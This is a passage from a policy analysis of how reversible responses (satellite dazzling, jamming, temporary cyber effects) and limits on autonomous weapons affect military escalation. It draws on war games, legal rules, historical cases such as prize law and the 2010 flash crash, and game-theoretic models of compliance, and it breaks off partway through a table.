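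The same laser can temporarily dazzle a satellite's sensor or permanently damage it. If the atmosphere made no difference, a laser that can just dazzle a satellite low in the sky, 1,000 kilometres away, would deliver four times as much light minutes later, when the satellite passed overhead at 500 kilometres. Whether this damages the sensor depends on its design, which the owner keeps secret. The attacker may not learn the result, because only the satellite's operator can tell whether the attack worked. A could accidentally blind a satellite while believing that it had only dazzled it, or B could claim damage that never happened.

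Official and independent descriptions of these lasers include both reversible and permanent effects. The foundation's 2025 survey reports that the United States has low-power lasers that could "dazzle, and possibly blind" imaging satellites, though it found no sign that the military had made them operational. U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* describes Chinese ground-based lasers that can disrupt, degrade or damage satellite sensors. A country that sees another building such a laser cannot tell whether it is meant to disrupt sensors temporarily or damage them permanently.

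A satellite's owner normally cannot repair a blinded sensor in orbit and has to launch another satellite. Dazzling does no such damage, but its military effect can be lasting. Russia has a mobile laser dazzler, Peresvet, linked to the protection of its road-mobile nuclear missiles. A satellite in low orbit sees a given road for only a few minutes per pass. If the laser dazzles it then, the owner permanently loses that picture, and the missile launchers may have moved by the next pass.

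Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites, and finds that only non-destructive methods are in use in active conflicts. France and Germany have expressed interest in non-destructive lasers. The report also gives a practical reason for restraint, which is that debris can hit anyone's satellites, including the attacker's. Tests of anti-satellite weapons by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, and 2,773 of them, or 40 per cent, are still in orbit.

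Fear of escalation may have little to do with why states choose reversible weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Laser weapons for space?* (2026), Lieutenant General Rick Zellmann, deputy commander of US Space Command, says nobody would attack 10,000 satellites with individual missiles. He finds lasers and similar weapons attractive because each shot costs little. States that choose reversible weapons for their price may switch to destructive ones if those become cheaper or work better.

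### Why the law on countermeasures does not cover force

The international rules on countermeasures favour responses that a state can undo. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but international law permits it because the other state broke an obligation first. For instance, a state might suspend an aviation agreement until its neighbour pays the compensation it owes. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 49(3), states must, as far as possible, take countermeasures in a way that allows them to resume performing the suspended obligation.

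This follows from the purpose of a countermeasure, which is to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. Once that state complies, both sides should be able to return to normal. The requirement applies only "as far as possible", because a state cannot reverse every effect of what it does. According to the Commission's commentary, a state with several lawful and effective options should choose one that lets it resume its obligations. The International Court of Justice had also described reversibility as a condition in a 1997 case about Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube. It did not have to apply the condition, because it had already found the diversion disproportionate.

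Article 49(3) does not govern the use of force, because Article 50 rules out force as a countermeasure. A could not justify shooting down B's drone by calling it a countermeasure and offering to pay for a new one. A state that uses force normally has to rely on self-defence, which requires an armed attack and a response that is necessary and proportionate. Those conditions limit how much force a state may use, but they do not require the damage to be reversible, so a state under attack may still sink the attacking ship. A might argue instead that it was policing its own airspace, but B disputes A's claim to that airspace.

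Jamming is harder to classify. If it breaks an obligation to B but falls short of force, A could defend it as a countermeasure, and Article 49(3) would then favour jamming that A can end. But A would normally have to call on B to stop before acting. A would also act at its own risk, since a countermeasure against a state that has done nothing wrong is itself unlawful. A drone that jams every intruder on sight fits these conditions poorly, because it issues no demand and acts before anyone has established the facts.

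### Evidence on how people respond

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the means of an attack affects how strongly people want to retaliate. In their survey experiment, published in 2019, members of the American public read about an attack on a US power plant. Slides from NSI (2018) show nine versions of the story, which combined each means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with each effect (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Respondents were less willing to support air strikes in response to a hack than to a bombing that did the same harm.

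The survey supports the idea that a cyber response is less provocative than a missile, but it provides little evidence about reversibility, because deaths from a cyberattack are as permanent as deaths from a bombing. The respondents were also ordinary citizens rather than ministers with a few minutes to decide.

Studies of governments are also fairly reassuring. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reported research finding that states very rarely escalate a cyber conflict, and even more rarely turn it into a conventional one. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer a way out of escalation.

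A large series of war games gives more cause for concern. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on games played by 580 people in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020, mostly in the United States. Seventy-one per cent of the players were American, and more than half were professionals with at least fifteen years of experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour incited an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

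Some teams received a hack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Its effect was temporary, but the team could neither know nor choose when it would end. Some teams learned that the neighbour had a similar hack against them. Teams were assigned at random to receive the hack, this information, both or neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the hack, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
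|---|---|---|---|
| A hack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| A hack and a weakness of its own | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

The percentages imply that about eight of the 97 teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons, all of them among the 50 that had the hack. If having the hack had no effect on nuclear use, the chance that all eight would be among those 50 is about 1 in 270. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without the hack wrote one into their plans for that scenario.

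Many players said they used the hack because it was a "less escalatory option", but the most common reason was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. All but four of these plans included the hack, and 19 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. A temporary effect can encourage such combined attacks. If the neighbour's missiles will become usable again at an unknown time, an attacker who wants to destroy them has a reason to do so immediately.

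Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the hack stronger than a real one is likely to be. Each team submitted one plan per scenario and faced no live opponent, so none had to deal with a reaction. No team received a permanent version of the hack, so the games cannot show whether the temporary effect itself made players bolder. They do show that experienced people can regard an attack on nuclear command systems as a mild step.

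### Temporary interference with warning systems

The side that suffers the interference may take it much more seriously. In 2018, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned that nuclear-armed states use some of the same satellites, radars and communications for both nuclear and conventional operations, which he calls entanglement. A satellite that watches for nuclear missiles may also help to intercept conventional ones. An enemy in a conventional war might disable it only to protect its own conventional missiles, but the satellite's owner might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to begin.

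According to the Space Force fact sheet, American intelligence suggests that China may be developing jammers that target protected US military satellite communications at extremely high frequencies. The United States uses such satellites for both ordinary military operations and nuclear command. A Chinese officer who jammed them to isolate a fleet could therefore also interfere with orders to nuclear forces.

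Knowing that the interference is reversible would do little to reassure the owner of a missile-warning satellite. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent, so an enemy planning a surprise attack would need to dazzle the warning satellites only for that long. The owner would have to decide what the interference means while it is still going on. Hendrickx notes speculation that the Peresvet laser might target missile-warning satellites as well as imaging ones. If that is right, even a brief test of the laser on a warning satellite could cause a crisis.

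*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three further ways that computer operations could cause unintended escalation. A state might mistake spying on its nuclear systems for an attack on them. Malicious software might spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one. Or a third country might carry out an operation that the victim blames on its main rival. In the first case, the intruder may not have altered anything, so it would have nothing to reverse.

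Automation could remove the time needed to discover a mistake. Some teams in the war games responded to their own weakness by automating nuclear launches or delegating them to junior commanders. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a ten-minute interruption could start a nuclear war even if the system then recovered.

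A state can reduce the danger by not attacking a rival's warning and nuclear command systems, even with temporary effects. However, it may not know which systems those are, because the rival keeps their functions secret. If it does attack one, a message over a crisis channel might help reassure the rival, but a state preparing a first strike would send the same message.

### Frequent use and attacks that do not stop

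Rowe himself worried that reversible attacks might encourage governments to attack more often, since the attacker has less to lose, but he argued that attackers would still face outrage, sanctions and counterattacks. The war in Ukraine suggests that these risks do not deter much once fighting has begun. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector by the two sides between February 2022 and March 2025, or about four a month. That total does not show whether either side would have done something more destructive without these operations.

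A reversible response can be used more often than a destructive one and still do less damage. Suppose that shooting at a drone always destroys it, while jamming it causes a crash one time in ten. If A jams fewer than ten drones for each one it would otherwise have shot, it will destroy fewer on average. But each jamming also gives B another chance to misread what A is doing, and counting lost drones does not measure that risk.

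Whether a cyber operation leads to escalation probably depends as much on the circumstances as on the tool. According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), cyber operations can relieve pressure in fairly calm periods but make an acute crisis more dangerous. That would explain why studies of ordinary cyber conflict find little escalation. It also fits the war games, in which 45 per cent of the teams that had only the hack used it in the first scenario and 82 per cent in the second, when nuclear war seemed close. A government that has hacked a rival for years without serious consequences may therefore be wrong to expect the same calm during a military confrontation.

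A reversible response may also fail to stop a real attack. Jamming a radio control link does nothing to a drone that doesn't use one, and Russian and Ukrainian forces already steer some drones through long fibre-optic cables for this reason. Jamming also achieves less against a drone that can do more without its operators, so A must choose sooner between letting the drone pass and destroying it. Jamming may make matters worse, because it prevents B from recalling a drone that has strayed by mistake.

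The farther away A detects a drone, the more time it has to try mild measures first. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. A could spend 60 seconds warning it and another 60 jamming it, and still have 80 seconds to shoot. If A first detects the drone at 2 kilometres, it has 40 seconds for all three. Better radar can therefore make reversible responses more practical. But even 200 seconds may be too short for an officer to approve each step, so A has to decide beforehand which steps the machine may take alone.

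## Limits on what a system may do before a human decides

A simple rule lets a machine take reversible steps alone and requires a human to approve everything else. One side's drone could follow the other's, warn it and jam it briefly without asking anyone, but an officer would have to approve a shot. The machine would then act quickly only in ways its own side can stop. But a mild response may fail against a real attack, so planners must weigh that risk against the risk of destroying something harmless.

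### When the rule pays

Suppose an unidentified craft approaches, and A can either destroy it or respond reversibly. The better choice depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the threat is real
- F, the loss from destroying a harmless target
- c, the cost of a reversible response that turns out to be needless
- q, the chance that the reversible response fails to stop a real attack
- R, the loss if an attack gets through

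Assume that destroying the craft always stops a real attack. A then loses something by destroying it only if it was harmless, so the expected loss is

(1 − p)F

A reversible response costs c if the craft was harmless. If the attack is real, the response fails with chance q and A loses R. The expected loss is

(1 − p)c + pqR

The reversible response is better when its expected loss is smaller, which means that pqR is less than (1 − p)(F − c). Dividing both sides by (1 − p)qR gives

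p/(1 − p) < (F − c)/(qR)

The left side is the odds that the threat is real. With F = 100, c = 5, q = 0.3 and R = 40, the right side is 95/12, or about 7.9, so the reversible response is better until p reaches about 0.89. If R is 1,000, the right side falls to 95/300, and the reversible response is better only until p reaches about 0.24. The table adds two variations. All the numbers are invented, and c is 5 throughout.

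| What is at stake | F | q | R | Reversible response is better up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small uncrewed boat | 100 | 0.3 | 40 | p = 0.89 |
| A crewed warship | 100 | 0.3 | 1,000 | p = 0.24 |
| A crewed warship, and the target may be an airliner | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1,000 | p = 0.77 |
| A crewed warship that can still shoot if the mild response fails | 100 | 0.05 | 1,000 | p = 0.66 |

An uncrewed boat that protects only itself should almost always start with the reversible response, because its owner can accept losing it. Also, most craft that approach a peacetime patrol are not attacking, so p starts low. In the earlier Patriot illustration, silence alone left p at about 0.02, far below every limit in the table.

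Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and p is especially easy to get wrong. Image-recognition software may be 95 per cent confident that an object is an armed drone, but that is little evidence of whether the drone is about to attack. F is larger than the price of the target, because the rival may retaliate for a mistaken shot.

Planners should therefore do this reasoning before a patrol and turn it into a short list of permitted acts, instead of having the drone calculate odds in flight. A short list can also help the people in charge predict what the drone will do. CNAS warned in 2021 that even systems built on written rules can be so complex that their operators do not know what the systems will do.

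### Ships under missile attack

A warship defending itself against missiles is the strongest case for letting a machine destroy something without human approval. Hundreds of people may be aboard, so R is very large. A missile detected 20 kilometres away and travelling at 300 metres a second arrives in 67 seconds, and one flying three times as fast arrives in 22. Following the missile or sending a radio warning would not stop it, so q is 1 for those responses.

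Some reversible responses do work against missiles. A ship can jam a missile's guidance radar or launch decoys, and shoot if they fail. The last row of the table covers this situation, where the chance to shoot later lowers q and makes the mild response worth trying first. A fast missile may not leave time to shoot later, in which case the ship has to jam, launch decoys and shoot at the same time.

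Within about fourteen months, the United States Navy waited too long to defend one ship and fired too soon from another. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet and challenged it by radio, both reversible steps, but had left the ship's automatic anti-missile gun on standby. The United States afterwards stressed in its rules of engagement that captains did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. In July 1988 the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

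A navy can avoid some of this trade-off by giving the machine different authority over different targets. No airliner flies just above the sea at 300 metres a second, so a machine that fires only at small, fast, very low objects heading for the ship is unlikely to kill passengers. A human should approve shots at anything that might have people aboard. The machine may still confuse the two kinds of target, as the Patriot's computer did when it classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile.

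### What human approval adds

Requiring an officer to approve a shot helps only if the officer has time to learn something the machine missed. Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Reversible steps can restore some of that time. If A's drone spends a minute following and warning an intruder, the officer sees how the intruder reacts before deciding whether to fire.

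People with time and good information still make mistakes. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes commanding an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, Ramos's snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in the same place, so he authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos believes that a system combining sensor feeds might have caught the contradiction, but he wants such systems to inform the decision, not make it.

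His argument is about close combat on land. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, where sensors have less clutter to sort through. That distinction is sound for recognising targets in wartime, but it is less useful for peacetime patrols, where even a clear radar picture may not show what the other side intends.

### Time and area limits

A commander can restrict where a machine may act and for how long. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or request input from the operator.

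Time limits on unattended weapons date back at least to the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which banned free-floating contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. The rules were meant to keep mines from outlasting their purpose, but stray mines kept sinking ships for years after both world wars.

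An area limit fails if the machine is wrong about its position. Even if B's drone had an electronic fence along the line that A claims, a faulty sensor would still have taken it across. Someone can also cause the same error deliberately by spoofing the drone's navigation signals. The two sides may also draw their fences in different places, so that both drones patrol the same water while each stays inside its own permitted area.

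A time limit can back up an area limit because it does not depend on knowing the system's position. A boat moving at 10 metres a second can travel up to 72 kilometres in two hours. If its permission to move expires after ten minutes unless an operator renews it, it can go at most 6 kilometres under its own power. But a short limit is also risky, because a boat that shuts down in a shipping lane becomes an obstacle, and one that stops near a rival's navy may be easy to seize. Permission to fire can safely expire sooner than permission to move, because losing it does not stop the boat.

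### Lost links and recall

Every uncrewed craft needs a default action for when it loses contact with its operators, such as returning home, waiting in place, landing or carrying on. B's programmers made an especially dangerous choice for their drone in the disputed strip, because losing the link gave it more freedom to fire. A safer default removes permissions, so the drone may still navigate, avoid collisions and record its surroundings, but may no longer fire.

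From the late 1950s, American nuclear bomber crews on an alert flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a broken radio would stop an attack. The Pentagon applied similar reasoning in the 2012 version of its autonomy directive. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it was not to choose and attack targets that an operator had not already selected.

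The obvious weakness is that an enemy can disable a whole force's weapons by jamming it. In War on the Rocks, one of the people who revised the directive in 2023 argues that the war in Ukraine has shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary because electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones. That is a persuasive reason to let some weapons continue without a link in wartime, but on a peacetime patrol, going home usually means losing one night of surveillance. Armed forces therefore need different defaults for war and peacetime, and an officer with clear authority to switch between them.

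If a drone always takes the shortest route home, an enemy can predict the route and wait along it. The route may also cross a border. Holding position avoids both problems until the drone runs low on fuel.

Unlike a default, a recall requires somebody to send an order. A bill that the Office of Senator Coons (2026) released in June would require a way for people to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The requirement is sensible, but it cannot guarantee that the order arrives. Suppose A recalls 100 drones and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving the order. On average, five will fly on, and the chance that all 100 receive it is about 0.6 per cent. Repeating the order helps if the failures are random, but much less if a jammer covers the area.

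An enemy could also forge a recall, but that would cut short one of A's patrols, whereas a forged order to attack could start a war. A machine can therefore reasonably accept a recall on weaker proof than it needs for any order that expands its authority. A recall cannot undo a shot, so it is most useful in the first minutes, before a drone has reached the other side's forces.

### Firing only after being fired upon

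A rule of never firing first suits uncrewed craft better than crewed ones, because a drone boat that waits for the first shot has no crew to lose. R is therefore small in the formula, which favors waiting. The case for waiting is weaker if the boat is escorting a crewed ship, because waiting then puts that ship at risk as well.

The rule that Horowitz and Scharre proposed requires an agreed definition of an attack and machines that can reliably tell when somebody has fired at them. Suppose each drone wrongly detects incoming fire once in 10,000 hours of patrolling. A fleet of 100 drones, each patrolling 2,000 hours a year, would have 20 false alarms a year. Each time, the drone would fire first, but its software would record the shot as return fire. Engineers could let a drone fire only after two different sensors agree that it is under attack, or only after it has been physically damaged.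 Waiting for damage is safer for everyone else, but a damaged drone may be unable to fire.

A rival can also provoke an autonomous system on purpose, for example by firing a single shot from a cheap drone to draw a response near a fishing fleet, then publishing the video. In questions his office released in June 2026, Senator Gallego asked the US defence secretary whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' efforts to undermine American rights to use foreign bases and airspace by causing or exploiting incidents with autonomous weapons. A rule requiring the system to withdraw after one response would limit what such a provocation could achieve.

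### Circuit breakers and the crash of May 2010

A circuit breaker halts automatic action when a set limit is crossed, so that people can look at what is happening. Stock exchanges use them, and the best-known example of a very short pause was on May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index was down more than 9 per cent at one point. The crash caused about $1 trillion in losses, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, though prices mostly recovered the same afternoon.

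The two US market regulators later reconstructed how it happened. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements to trade at a later date) tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the market's volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

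At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Regulators say this happened because selling pressure eased and buyers became more interested during the pause. The fund's program kept selling under the same rule for several more minutes, but by then the market had enough buyers.

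The pause covered only the futures, and the prices of many individual shares kept collapsing for some minutes, with some shares selling for a cent. The exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, because the existing ones were triggered only by moves in the market as a whole.

When the Chicago exchange stopped, every trader on it had to stop, because trades there had to go through the exchange. Two rival navies share no system that could hold back both sides' weapons, so if only one pauses, the other can continue. Nor can anyone cancel a missile hit the next morning, as an exchange can cancel a trade.

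The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes that treaties require a common circuit breaker in all military AI systems. An "escalation metric" would combine signs such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, the systems on all sides would pause or reduce offensive action but continue surveillance. The center acknowledges that an aggressor might stay just below the limit and still achieve its aims.

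Verification is probably a harder problem. The proposal cites the success of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors can watch a physical stockpile being destroyed. But they could not easily confirm that secret software on thousands of drones would pause as required during a war. The suggested signs also change over hours or days, too slowly to help in a ninety-second encounter.

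A country can still limit how far its own machines may go before a human decides. In the earlier model of an exchange, each side only answers the other's last act, so the exchange ends when either side stops answering. Suppose each reply is 20 per cent stronger than the act before it, and A's machines may reply only twice before an officer has to decide. The last act is then B's second reply, at about 2.1 times the size of the original incident. Because the limit is on the number of replies rather than on time, it works equally well at machine speed, when no telephone call could arrive in time.

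The same limit leaves A exposed if B is attacking deliberately. B could send two cheap decoys to use up A's replies, then launch its real attack. A can reduce this danger by having its machines withdraw when the breaker trips and by exempting the missile defence of crewed ships from the limit. An officer would also need a quick way to lift the limit. These risks are easier to accept for small uncrewed patrols than for a fleet, which is another reason to try breakers on patrols first.

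### American rules in late 2026

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current public text dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and Lawfare has noted that it bans no type of weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not define an appropriate level or specify who decides what it is.

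The directive sorts weapons by how much an operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select its own targets, but a person can step in and stop it. Other autonomous weapons need no further operator action once activated. New autonomous weapons normally require an extra review by senior officials before development and again before use.

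The exceptions to that review resemble the decision rule, although the directive does not use the idea of reversibility. Senior officials do not have to review supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment, a case where R is large and time is short. They also do not have to review autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Such force could include some jamming, and it usually does little lasting harm.

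The Department of Defense's directive has several gaps that matter for escalation. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or mines, so it does not cover an unarmed drone that strays over a border. Breaking Defense reported that officials can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and that as of 2019 no weapon had had to go through it. Practice may also fall short of policy. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines are separate from the directive, but some of the projects involved target recognition.

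On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. The new version is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, but the government had not published a new text by late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report that draws on the Washington Post. The Pentagon is not known to have published one since.

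The direction of the revision is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Trump's order in June to update the directive suggests it was still in force then, so the memo's effect is unclear. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* is more cautious, saying the January policy implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. On June 12, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

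Congress may write some of the rules into law, which would make them harder for a defence secretary to change. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the Senate bill, like the directive, does not define human judgment. A law would do more to prevent escalation if it named the actions a machine may take alone and the conditions under which its authority to fire expires.

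### American and Chinese statements on human control

The clearest agreement between the United States and China on human control of weapons concerns nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, both governments said that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement was easy to make, since neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, but it gave officials in both governments common wording to cite. It did not cover conventional weapons or set up any way to verify compliance.

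The pledge Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 is broader, because it concerns major military actions of any kind. That September, however, on the last day of United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards from a non-binding text, according to Tan. One would have had humans review targets identified by AI before a strike, and others would have required systems to work predictably and reliably. Governments may object to wording in a document meant for every country and still accept it in an agreement with one rival. But a Chinese official comparing the two positions would have reason to ask which one American commanders will follow.

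## Why rivals keep, cheat on or abandon these arrangements

Governments keep an agreement about drones as long as they expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. This expectation depends on what they think the rival will do and how much either side could gain by breaking the agreement first. In a crisis, both factors can change within hours, even though the agreement stays the same.

### A game with two patrols

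Suppose A and B have agreed that their drones in the disputed strip will stay 500 metres apart and will not jam each other. Every night, each government decides whether to comply or cheat without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A cheats | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

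If both sides comply, both can watch the strip and neither loses a drone. If only one side cheats, it gets closer pictures and pushes the other's drones aside, but the higher risk of a collision leaves it slightly worse off than if both had complied. The side that complies while the other cheats does worst.

Let r be the chance, in A's judgement, that B will comply. Complying gives A an average of 4r. Cheating gives A

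3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r

If A thinks B will comply with probability r, A does better by complying when 4r is greater than 2 + r, which means r is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only by working together. Both sides like the agreement, and each breaks it only if it doubts that the other will comply.

Now suppose that striking first brings a large advantage, which raises the lone cheat's payoff from 3 to 5. Cheating then gives A an average of 5r + 2(1 − r), or 2 + 3r. Complying would be better only if r were above 2, which is impossible because r is a probability. A therefore does better by cheating even if B is certain to comply. B faces the same choice, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both cheat and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each by complying.

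A naval crisis between the United States and China could resemble the second game, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), in which Shugart developed his proposals for uncrewed craft. It argues that in the missile age, the fleet that attacks effectively first usually wins. If a navy with eight ships surprises one with ten and sinks four of them, it has the larger fleet within minutes. Chinese doctrine stresses sudden attack, and both sides would want to disable the other's command systems early. But the study also finds that Chinese doctrine emphasizes "effective control" of a crisis, which includes not starting a war by accident. Outside a crisis, when neither fleet is at stake, both countries are probably playing the first game.

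Repeated encounters can make compliance the better choice even in the second game. Suppose B complies until A cheats and never again afterwards, and let d be the chance that each encounter will be followed by another. Complying throughout is worth 4/(1 − d) to A, while cheating now is worth 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Complying is better if d is above one-third. Peacetime patrols easily meet this condition because the same drones will be back the next day. A government that expects war this week may estimate d to be much lower.

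An accident can also end compliance between two sides that both want to comply. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is honest. B's drones come too close in 5 per cent of encounters if B is honest, because of faults, and in 60 per cent if it is cheating. After one close approach, even an accidental one, A's confidence that B is honest falls to 43 per cent (0.045/0.105), and A starts cheating.

Suppose instead that B reports the fault at once and turns the drone round as promised. An honest government does this nine times in ten, and a cheating one twice in ten. A's confidence in B is then 77 per cent, enough for A to keep complying. If the same software fault sends another drone too close the next night, A's confidence falls to only 56 per cent, even if B explains it equally well.

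The three methods help with this kind of failure. Deconfliction makes close approaches rarer, a crisis channel carries the explanation, and a reversible response gives A time to hear it. But none of them greatly reduces what an attacker gains by striking first, so they offer little protection against a government that has decided to escalate.

### Prize law and the submarine

Prize law shows both ways a rule can fail. In wartime, a warship that met a merchant ship had to stop it and examine its papers and cargo. If the ship was liable to capture, the warship took it to port, where a court ruled on the seizure. A captain could sink it only in limited circumstances and first had to bring everyone aboard to safety. A cruiser could follow these rules at little risk because it outgunned almost any merchant ship, and it had room for prisoners.

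Submarines in 1914 had thin hulls, no room for prisoners and no spare sailors to take a captured ship to port. At first, German captains still followed part of the procedure. On October 20, 1914, the submarine U-17 stopped the British steamer Glitra off Norway, ordered the crew into lifeboats, sank the ship and towed the boats towards the coast.

Britain soon made this much more dangerous by arming merchant ships and encouraging their captains to steer at submarines. It also sent out warships disguised as freighters, which opened fire once a submarine had surfaced nearby. A submarine captain who followed the rules now risked the lone complier's payoff of 0. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, in which its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing nearly 1,200 people.

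The danger to submarines only partly explains why Germany abandoned the rules. Under American pressure, Germany promised in May 1916 to resume warning merchant ships and saving lives. That autumn its submarines sank more than 300,000 tons of shipping a month while largely observing the rules. But the German naval staff calculated that without the rules, submarines could sink 600,000 tons a month and force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany dropped the restrictions on February 1, 1917. The United States entered the war in April, and Britain held out.

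By 1915 the rule had become dangerous to follow. In 1917 German leaders thought that breaking it would win the war. The game fits both decisions only loosely, because the two sides faced different choices. Britain stretched the law with its blockade and decoys, and Germany with its submarines.

Governments later restored the rule without making it any safer to follow. A 1936 protocol required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. The United States had accepted this requirement in a 1930 treaty, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

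Rules for drones are therefore more likely to last if a side can follow them without losing much when the other side cheats. If a rule tells drones to turn away at 500 metres, a drone that obeys it loses a minute or two when its rival does not. A rule that makes a drone broadcast its position before it may defend a ship is riskier to follow, because the side that obeys it could lose the ship if its rival cheats.

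### The border between India and China

India and China have signed several agreements since 1993 to keep the peace along their disputed Himalayan border. A 1996 agreement limits heavy weapons and large exercises near the line that separates their forces, and bars both armies from opening fire within two kilometres of it. It also called for an exchange of maps, because the two governments disagree about where the line runs. They never completed the exchange, so patrols from both armies kept entering ground that both countries claimed.

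On June 15, 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with stones, clubs and iron bars. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. These were the first deaths in fighting between the two armies since 1975.

CNAS concludes that the agreements did not stop deliberate escalation but may have saved lives, because limits on weapons led the soldiers to fight with fists and clubs. India's foreign minister explained it slightly differently at the time, saying that the Indian soldiers had carried firearms but had not used them, in keeping with the agreements. If so, they followed the most important rule during a brawl that violated others. The game can't represent this because it gives each side a single choice between complying and cheating. Fear of war between two nuclear powers might have produced the same restraint without any agreement.

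Compliance weakened after the clash. India reportedly gave its commanders more freedom to use guns, and in September soldiers fired shots on the border for the first time in decades. Each government blamed the other, and both sent tens of thousands of extra troops to the border. By 2024, according to CNAS, some Indians considered the agreements almost meaningless because both sides regularly violated them. That October the two governments partly repaired the rules by settling on patrol arrangements for the last two places where their troops still blocked each other.

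The soldiers at Galwan could fight without shooting because they had other ways to use force, but a patrol drone armed only with a gun has none. Its owner could add lights, a loudspeaker and a jammer, and program it never to fire first, but the other side would have no way to confirm how it was programmed.

### What an outsider can check

CNAS divides the facts about an uncrewed craft into those that a rival can probably check and those it probably cannot.

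| Question about a rival's craft | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|
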